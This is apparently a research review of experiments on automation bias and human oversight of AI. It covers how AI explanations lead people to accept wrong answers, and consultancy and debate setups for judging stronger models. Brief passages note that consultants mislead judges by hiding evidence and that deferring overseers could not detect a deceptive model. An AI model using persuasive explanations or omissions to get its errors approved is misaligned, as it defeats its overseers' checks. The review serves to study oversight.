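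| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had not opened everything needed | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 (39%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the students who erred had generally checked less beforehand. Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later accepted its wrong diagnosis opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught it. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in their first experiment, probably because almost everyone checked almost everything. The average checking score was 93.5%, which left little variation to explain who erred.

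This suggests that the way people come to make errors depends on how much they check. When they check too little, most errors come from not looking. If they start to look, they should make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining ones will come from looking and missing the contradiction. An employer who got every overseer to open the source documents behind an AI's answer should similarly expect fewer wrong approvals, with logs showing that the overseer had opened the right document in most of the cases that still went wrong.

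The evidence for this pattern is thin. The experiments differed in their training and in what the students had seen the aid do. Bahner and colleagues also scored checking against all the relevant readings, while the 93.5% counts only the strictly necessary ones, so the same behaviour would look more careless on their longer list. The experiment with the 21% error rate also fits the pattern badly, because few students erred but most of those who did had checked too little. Some of its students had seen the aid fail during training, which may partly explain the low rate.

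The figures range from 21% to 74%, too widely for any one of them to be quoted as the rate of automation bias. Results varied even under quite similar conditions. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, five of 14 students followed a wrong diagnosis from the most automated aid after it had made 18 correct ones. In the second, three of the 22 students who had never seen the aid fail did so after 20 correct diagnoses. The difference could easily be due to chance, or the second group could have benefited from an extra practice session.

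Bahner and colleagues also had the aid stay silent during two faults, to see whether students would find them without an alarm, which required opening readings when nothing seemed wrong. Students who missed the first silent fault had not checked significantly less than those who found it. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis also did not miss more silent faults than the others. With 23 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but these results agree with the drone experiments in suggesting that checking what an aid reports and looking for what it leaves out are separate habits.

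### Harder checks and quicker approvals

People checked less when checking took more work. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis needed only two readings, 93.1% when it needed three or four, and 91.1% when it also needed interventions.

The drop is small, but so was the difference in effort. Even the hardest check in AutoCAMS meant opening two readings and making two adjustments, and the students were freshly trained, had just been warned to check, and knew they were in an experiment. Somebody checking an AI's answer might have to read a long court judgment or rerun an analysis. The AutoCAMS figures can't be extended to such tasks, but people are unlikely to skip fewer steps when each one takes half an hour.

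On the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the repairs completed fewer checking steps than the others. Most still opened the readings, but they tended to skip the checks that required operating the controls. Manzey and colleagues link this to the students never having to operate the controls after a diagnosis. By taking over the repairs, the aid may have made them less inclined to operate the controls for checking as well. A programmer who has stopped writing code might likewise still read an AI's code but no longer bother to run it.

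All three groups with an aid also gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while they kept opening the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues call this an optimisation, and in principle the students didn't need the readings they skipped. But 11 students looked at every essential reading and still missed the contradiction, and a few redundant readings might have given them another chance to notice it.

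Students also accepted the most automated aid's diagnosis faster, in about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for each of the other two aids, although the diagnoses were identical. Once students confirmed the diagnosis, that aid took over the manual work, so its users had more to gain from a quick decision.

An earlier experiment with a similar aid had the opposite result. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of support: a computerised guide to finding faults, an aid that gave a diagnosis and advice, and an aid that carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The operators with the veto spent the time they saved on examining the fault. In the tenth of trials when the aid broke down completely, their diagnoses slowed less than those of the operators who had been getting advice.

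Timing could explain why one highly automated aid led to more checking and the other to less. Manzey and colleagues point out that the veto design gave operators a fixed interval before the aid sent the repair order. Operators could not speed up the repair by approving it early, so checking during the interval did not delay it. In the later experiment, every second of checking delayed the repair. If this explanation is right, the timing of an approval step could matter as much as how much work the aid does. But Manzey and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because the veto experiment also had strong practice effects.

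The veto experiment also didn't test commission errors. Its aid failed by giving no support at all, which the operators could hardly overlook, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. Under a veto rule, a wrong repair also goes ahead if an operator looks without taking in what they see and does nothing, while an approval rule at least requires them to act before the repair begins.

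## Experiments on explanations that support a wrong answer

A language model usually gives reasons with its answer, unlike most of the aids in the cockpit and process-control experiments. In most experiments so far, these explanations have made people agree with the AI more often, so people are more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Designers have hoped that explanations would help people catch the AI's mistakes, since a wrong answer should be harder to defend than a right one.

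### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One false claim correctly credited the baseball manager Joe Torre with four World Series championships and 2,326 wins, but ranked him third in history for wins instead of fifth.

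Sixteen people saw only the claims. Four other groups of 16 each had a different kind of help:

- ten passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia;
- a short explanation by ChatGPT, based on the same passages, that included a verdict on the claim;
- both the passages and the explanation;
- two arguments by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it.

People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. The passages raised this to 73% and ChatGPT's explanations to 74%. The explanations took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. These averages include the 22% of claims on which ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, where the results were very different.

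| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim, and less accurate than chance. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, much like the AutoCAMS students, who worked at their usual pace when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

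People who saw only ChatGPT's explanation accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. Skitka's students followed wrong directives at the same rate, but the two figures are hard to compare. People who saw those claims without ChatGPT's help got about half of them wrong, so its help accounts for only about 14 of the 65 points. Skitka's students could also check the directives against perfect gauges on their screens, while ChatGPT's readers had only their own knowledge, because the instructions discouraged them from searching the internet. They were sensible to trust a source that was right 78% of the time. Automation bias requires contrary evidence that people could have checked, so these readers' errors are weak evidence of it.

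The group with both the passages and the explanation is more like the pilot with gauges. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read more than the explanation, and most said they had based their judgments on the passages. They were still right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. By Si and colleagues' figures, the passages also lacked some of the evidence needed for about 12 of the 44 claims that ChatGPT got wrong. If the difference is real, it suggests that an explanation can influence how people interpret the evidence against it.

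If the people who read only ChatGPT's explanations had overseen it, they would have made its answers slightly less accurate on average. Out of 100 claims, they would have corrected about eight of its 22 mistakes but overturned about ten of its 78 right answers.

Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people then had to choose between two arguments that could be equally convincing. For example, ChatGPT generated an argument for the false claim about Torre in which he ranked third, and one against it in which he ranked fifth. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong and fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy works out to about 69%, lower than with the ordinary explanation.

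### What the reasons add to the answer

Nobody in that experiment saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the verdict alone might have misled people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from "Theta", a fictitious AI model. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity AI. Each participant saw eight responses, covering every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

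| Theta's response | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The explanation raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by about five when Theta was wrong. But people accepted most of Theta's wrong answers even without the explanation.

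Accuracy in the right-hand column is very low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed, and participants agreed with a bare wrong answer more often than with a bare right one. The experiment shows how much difference the explanations and links made, but because it had no group without AI help, it can't show how many of the errors Theta caused.

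Participants rated the justification in wrong explanations at 5.51 out of 7 and in right ones at 5.52, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart by quality. They were also more confident when a wrong answer came with an explanation than when it came alone, and the share who would have asked a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. An explanation therefore seems able to lead people to stop searching for information because they feel they have already looked into the matter.

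Links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Most answers were still wrong after a participant opened a source, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. Some people may have missed the important passage, and others may have read it and preferred Theta's answer.

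A more recent experiment also compared explanations with an answer alone, but found no change in overall accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to use a table of facts to predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

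People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues had expected people's accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. The explanations could still have done harm. If they raised agreement by five percentage points in both cases, and the AI was right 70% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by 3.5 points because of its right answers and fall by 1.5 because of its wrong ones. People would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, but their accuracy would rise by two points overall, a change that would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

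The same arithmetic shows when an explanation lowers accuracy overall. Suppose it adds *g* points to people's accuracy when the AI is right and takes away *l* points when the AI is wrong. It does more harm than good only if the AI's error rate is above

*g* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

This threshold is about 70% for Theta's explanations compared with its bare answers. For ChatGPT's explanations, it is about 65% compared with no help, but only about 30% compared with the Wikipedia passages. These figures assume that all errors are equally serious and that people would go on trusting an AI that was often wrong. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would usually conclude that explanations help, especially with a better AI, and would miss that they do harm mainly when the AI makes the mistakes the overseer is supposed to catch.

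### Rejecting promising ideas

Most of these experiments paid participants a few dollars to answer questions whose answers had no consequences. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a real selection task. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose, had to decide which of 48 submissions to a global health challenge should be considered further. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, judged submissions without help, with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to advance or reject, or with both the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons.

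Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those without AI help. Adding reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with reasons. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

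This difference makes sense if people give more weight to an argument when they have no clear fact to counter it. A screener who thinks an idea is original has only an opinion, and may change it after reading a fluent argument from GPT-4 that the idea is derivative.

In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues compared 3,002 of the screeners' decisions with experts' in-depth evaluations. Screeners with AI help did better than those without, but those who saw GPT-4's reasons did no better than those who saw only its recommendation. According to an abstract reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2025), the increase in agreement with GPT-4 was 19 percentage points.

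The 2026 version of the research found less benefit from explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that bare recommendations improved the screeners' decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made screeners especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down substantially more submissions against the experts' judgment. The researchers concluded that the explanations replaced independent checking and so discouraged people from overruling GPT-4 when it was wrong.

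Both versions report that adding reasons to the recommendation did not improve screeners' performance, but they differ on whether screeners who saw the reasons did better than screeners without any help.

A rejection counts as wrongful here if an expert panel would have advanced the submission. This is a weaker standard than the true answer to a factual question, because the experts may have misjudged some ideas and nobody yet knows which would have succeeded. The explanations also led screeners to advance fewer submissions that the experts would have rejected, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. The explanations therefore partly traded one kind of error for another. That might be useful when screening payments for fraud, but it is bad for a competition meant to find unusual ideas.

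Okoone also reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not they saw its reasons, while the decisions of those who never saw its recommendations matched them 54% of the time. An organisation that monitored only how often its staff agreed with the AI would have missed the effect of the explanations. To find it, the organisation would have had to count wrongful rejections separately.

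### Plausible reasons, visible faults and right answers for the wrong reasons

An AI can give plausible or visibly faulty reasons for a wrong answer, or wrong reasons for a right answer. An experiment that records only whether the answer was right mixes these cases together.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) rated an AI model's explanations separately from its advice. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays with advice from a model trained for the study. The advice named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and was right for 70% of the images. It came with a written explanation, a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the model, both, or neither. Three radiologists had judged whether each piece of advice was right and how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

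Across all the images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the advice was wrong, however, people with only a written explanation were about six percentage points less accurate than people with only a heat map, and about seven points less accurate than people with both. Written explanations were most harmful when they supported wrong advice with relatively accurate information. People were then about ten percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

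An explanation can contain mostly true statements and still support the wrong conclusion. For instance, it might correctly describe a shadow in the lower left lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. An overseer who verified every sentence would find little wrong. To catch the error, they would also have to ask whether the same facts fit another diagnosis, which takes more knowledge than checking the facts.

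The participants liked the written explanations best. On average, they also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both were equally accurate. What people say they find useful is therefore a poor guide to which explanations an organisation should provide.

Visible faults help people reject wrong answers. One of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People who read one of these three were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for people who read one of the other nine.

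Contradictions also helped the fact-checkers. When people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation correctly rejected it, they cited a contradiction in about 41% of cases. One explanation said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in a New York City cemetery.

But people often miss or ignore this warning sign. About 70% of the people who read one of Theta's self-contradictory explanations still gave Theta's wrong answer, although the explanations were shorter than 180 words and required no special knowledge to follow. The benefit is also uncertain because the contradictions occurred by chance and in only three questions, which might have been easier than the others.

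The absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Nine of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained no contradictions, and a more capable model will presumably contradict itself less often when it is wrong. Yet consistency seems to persuade people. In the innovation experiment, Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. But GPT-4 wrote all of those reasons, so their agreement, unlike agreement among a pilot's instruments, was little evidence that it was right.

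A right answer can also come with wrong reasons. When this happened in the X-ray experiment, people with only a written explanation were about six points more accurate than people with a heat map or both. They accepted the right advice despite the poor reasons, which raised their accuracy but suggests that they weren't using the explanation to judge the advice. The same habit would lead them to accept wrong advice. Other people notice bad reasoning and reject a right answer because of it. In the fact-checking experiment, poor reasoning accounted for a quarter of the cases in which people wrongly rejected an explanation by ChatGPT.

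Bad explanations might also affect how well people judge later cases without the AI. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. During the main task, a quarter of them worked alone and a quarter saw only GPT-4o's classification. Another quarter saw the classification with a correct explanation, and the last quarter saw it with reasons that didn't match, which the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to give. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

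| Help during the main task | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3% |
| Classification only | 65.4% |
| Classification and correct reasons | 72.5% |
| Classification and wrong reasons | 63.3% |

Spitzer and colleagues interpret this as a misinformation effect, but the evidence for lasting harm is modest. The difference between people who had seen correct reasons and people who had seen wrong ones could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.085). Those who had seen wrong reasons also did about as well as the classification-only group, who had seen no reasons, and better than people who had worked alone. But they were significantly worse than the classification-only group at describing the three styles afterwards, which suggests that some had absorbed the false reasons. An overseer who approves many right answers might similarly pick up mistaken ideas about why they are right,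 and nobody would notice as long as the answers stayed right.

### When explanations helped people reject wrong answers

Explanations have sometimes reduced over-reliance. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and matched each one to one of five professions. A simple statistical classifier suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

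Zhang and colleagues took unusual care over the baseline. They chose 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong and that most people in a preliminary study had labelled differently from the classifier. A participant who accepted one of these wrong answers was therefore unlikely to have reached it alone. They also measured how difficult each biography was from the answers people gave without the AI:

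difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8,

where *a* is the share of people who chose the most common answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the classifier's suggestion. The advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights seemed to make people slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer. This may be because people have to recognise a surgeon's biography themselves to see that the highlighted words are a poor reason for calling the person a teacher.

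The result is less solid than the paper's title implies. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for how often people accepted the classifier's wrong answer (p = 0.039), but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, highlights only partly offset the harm from the classifier's wrong suggestions, and people who saw them still did worse than people without the AI.

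Highlighted words also direct people to the biography, which is the evidence for the decision, whereas people given a written argument can easily read that instead. The X-ray experiment fits this idea. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, people with both a heat map and a written explanation were about seven points more accurate than people with the written explanation alone. The heat map showed clinicians where to look on an image they could read for themselves, although it came from the same model and so was not an independent check.

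Explanations can help with hard tasks too, if they make the answer easy to check. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were more complex. A complex maze takes more effort to solve, but anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. With a difficult biography or X-ray, two answers may remain plausible however long a person studies it. This suggests that a task's difficulty matters less than whether the explanation gives the overseer something to test.

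Knowledge of the subject also seems to help people resist wrong explanations. In a dermatology study reported by DHInsights, a language model's plausible explanations could convince people without medical training even when the explanations rested on ambiguous features of the skin. Trained clinicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment and were more likely to use them to question how they had reached a diagnosis. But the experts in the innovation experiment were no more resistant than the other screeners. A dermatologist can check an explanation against a picture of the skin, while an expert judging whether an idea is original has much less to check it against.

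Even in the innovation experiment, reasons sometimes accompanied better scrutiny. In the mouse-tracking data, screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's recommendations to reject a submission on objective grounds were more likely to overrule them, particularly when GPT-4 had given its reasons. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners were sceptical or wanted more information to justify disagreeing. If they were already sceptical, the reasons may have given them specific statements to check against the application without prompting them to check.

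## Experiments in which people judge a model that knows more than they do

A pilot who doubts a fire warning has gauges to check and years of training in reading them, but someone who knows no law and asks an AI model whether a contract is enforceable has no comparable instruments or training. Researchers who study scalable oversight recreate this second situation by choosing questions that are too hard for the participants but whose answers experts know, then testing whether the participants can tell when a model is wrong.

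These experiments use different formats. In consultancy, the model argues for one of two answers, assigned at random, so it defends the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Supporters of debate hope that defending a false answer is harder than exposing it.

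Somebody who always agrees with an ordinary consultant will be right half the time, while somebody who always agrees with an open consultant will be right as often as the model is, which may be very often. Open consultancy is therefore closer to everyday use of AI. It also sets a harder standard, because a person has to be more accurate than the model to do better than simply deferring to it.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

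*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard in two experiments. In the first, the researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People gave a first answer, questioned a model for as long as they liked (typically about seven minutes), and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

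The model was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. One passage of the paper names GPT-4 instead, but the method description and the shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), both give GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked the model the questions directly beforehand, it correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions.

People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by copying its answers.

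Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and people gave the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also failed to give the right answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people could detect a wrong answer. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. That leaves 40 cases, about one mistake in five, in which people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from its replies. The instructions had coached them to do this, suggesting that they ask about specific facts and reset the conversation to see whether the model would repeat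 its claims.

On average, the odds people gave to the model's original answer rose about 4.5-fold when that answer was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. So people did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although some of the difference came from the model changing its answer.

Half of the participants also read an argument by GPT-3.5 for each answer before they questioned the model. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the others did, and were more accurate when it was wrong. Si and colleagues had found that reading arguments for both sides made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right, but Recchia and colleagues found no such drop. However, the benefit came from an unplanned analysis. Overall, final accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments also made people's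 stated probabilities less accurate, probably because it made them more hesitant to trust a model that was usually right.

These errors are a poor match for the pilot's, because the participants had no source except the model.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the other experiment, people could check the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they made a first guess, read an answer and explanation by a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

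Half the freelancers also received six questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For instance, one task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the two candidate verbs, one of which means to cry out.

After about 16 hours of research each, people with the suggested questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time.

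The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The paper's averages imply that, among people without the suggested questions, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer rose between the first guess and the final judgment, about sevenfold when it was right and about 3.5-fold when it was wrong. Someone undecided at first would have ended up 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one. These figures include the effects of both the research and reading the answer. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the freelancers who could earn $15 for every correct answer.

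Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants took the absence of contrary information as support for the answer. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer to a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

That can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and would find the flaw in a wrong answer one time in five. If they search and find no flaw, their confidence should rise slightly, to about 79%. But their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall, because the flaws they do find should lower it by much more than the unsuccessful searches raise it. Average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that people read too much into finding nothing,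 or into finding support for some detail of the explanation. A novice's web search may also be misleading on these questions, which is hard to rule out with only 12 of them.

A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who saw the answers, as expected if most of them usually ended up agreeing with GPT-4. Its answers may have helped poor researchers and held back good ones. The comparison group was too small to establish this, and its members were not randomly assigned, but the result is a reason for an employer with skilled researchers to be careful about showing them the AI's answer first. Everyone in the experiment made a quick guess before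 seeing any answer from GPT-4, and this was evidently not enough protection.

The suggested questions did not help people resist GPT-4's wrong answers, and they made people less confident in its right ones. Experts judged only 39% of the questions written for the wrong answers likely to steer a non-expert towards the truth. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the questions for checking them, so any misunderstanding could easily affect both.

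Whether the errors count as automation bias depends on how accessible the contrary evidence was. Participants could use the internet, and for every wrong answer the experts found at least one suggested question that could have led to useful information. But a layperson might need much longer than 20 minutes to work out how an exception to the hearsay rule applies. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count evidence as accessible if using it takes unreasonable labour, and by that standard some of these people were not showing automation bias, because they had been given an impossible task.

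### People who already know some of the answers

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on the factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a replication with a stronger model, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

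Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so these figures don't show that talking to the model made people less accurate. But they fit a simple strategy: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. If a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right on a share *a* of those same questions, the strategy beats deferring by

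*k* × (1 − *a*).

If a person knows 30% of the answers, correcting the model on those questions raises overall accuracy by nine percentage points when the model is right on 70% of them, but by only 1.5 points when it is right on 95%. The person doesn't need to be able to spot a bad argument to produce this gain, which disappears as the model's accuracy on those questions approaches 100%.

The reanalysis leaves half of the original result unexplained. Bowman's participants also beat the model on questions about long stories that they could consult for only five minutes. They could not have known those answers in advance, and the number of messages made no difference to their accuracy.

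### One advocate or two

Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, who varied the strength of the models that acted as consultants. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and their accuracy fell as a result. The arithmetic of consultancy shows what must have happened. If a judge agrees with the consultant at a rate *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, the judge's accuracy is

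½ + (*r* − *w*) ÷ 2.

If the stronger consultants had raised judges' agreement with right and wrong answers equally, accuracy would not have changed. They must therefore have raised agreement with wrong answers more. Agreement with wrong answers may also have had more room to rise, since judges presumably agreed with right answers more often to begin with.

A consultant can also mislead by leaving things out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in an earlier experiment with human consultants arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A warning light can't hide evidence from a pilot in this way, because it doesn't affect what the other gauges show.

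Debate gives the judge an opponent who has a reason to bring up whatever the other side leaves out. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared it with consultancy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, completed 448 sessions of each kind and could ask the models questions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after, but this average conceals two large effects:

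| Consultant's position | Judges' accuracy before | Judges' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 61% | 37% |

When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time.

Debate's ten-point advantage depends on the consultant being wrong in half of the sessions. If judges responded in the same way to a model that chose its own answer (open consultancy), their accuracy would match debate's once the model was right about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 75% of the time, they would reach about 72%, which is better than with debate but worse than if they always accepted the model's answer. Judges might also trust a model more if they knew that it had chosen its own position. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether debate beats a good model's honest opinion. Recchia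 and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged one pair of opposing statements. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51% to 49%.

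The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The final scores of 58% and 49% came from only about 90 and 80 people, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

An accuracy of 58% is also not very high. Carro and colleagues put the questions to five other commercial models, which they considered weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and these were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A person would have been right far more often by copying any of them than by weighing two speeches from the stronger model.

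However, a person who always copies a model never catches its mistakes, and could not detect whether it had learned to deceive. Deferring is a useful standard for accuracy, but it can't replace oversight. Debate at least moved people towards the truth on subjects they knew little about, without requiring them to trust either speaker.

### What kind of help lets people catch mistakes

Several research groups have given people other kinds of AI help and measured its effect separately for questions the AI had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

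Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 88% of the sentences correctly, while a typical person judged 75% correctly. The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the sentences it was least confident about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also used questions on which the AI had low confidence. They showed people the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation.

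In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 tasks, such as detecting lies and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some of their 416 raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with reasons. Others worked through smaller subtasks, most of which Gemini had already filled in.

| Help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
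|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations only | +8 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues: the same, with reasoning and verdicts | +15 points | significant fall |
| Xu and colleagues: two likely answers with explanations | +17 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues: three candidate answers with reasons | +7 points | −16 points |
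| Shi and colleagues: subtasks, mostly filled in | +11.5 points | −14 points |

None of these kinds of help made people significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes, and three were associated with more missed mistakes. The best result came from giving people evidence without the AI's conclusion. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which made no significant difference either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. They suspect people may have ignored it.

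When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list of candidates also did poorly, picking the right one only 11% of the time on a set of tasks about lying and 16% on a set about emotional conversations. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its ranking can't have swayed them. The wrong answer may have been the most plausible one.

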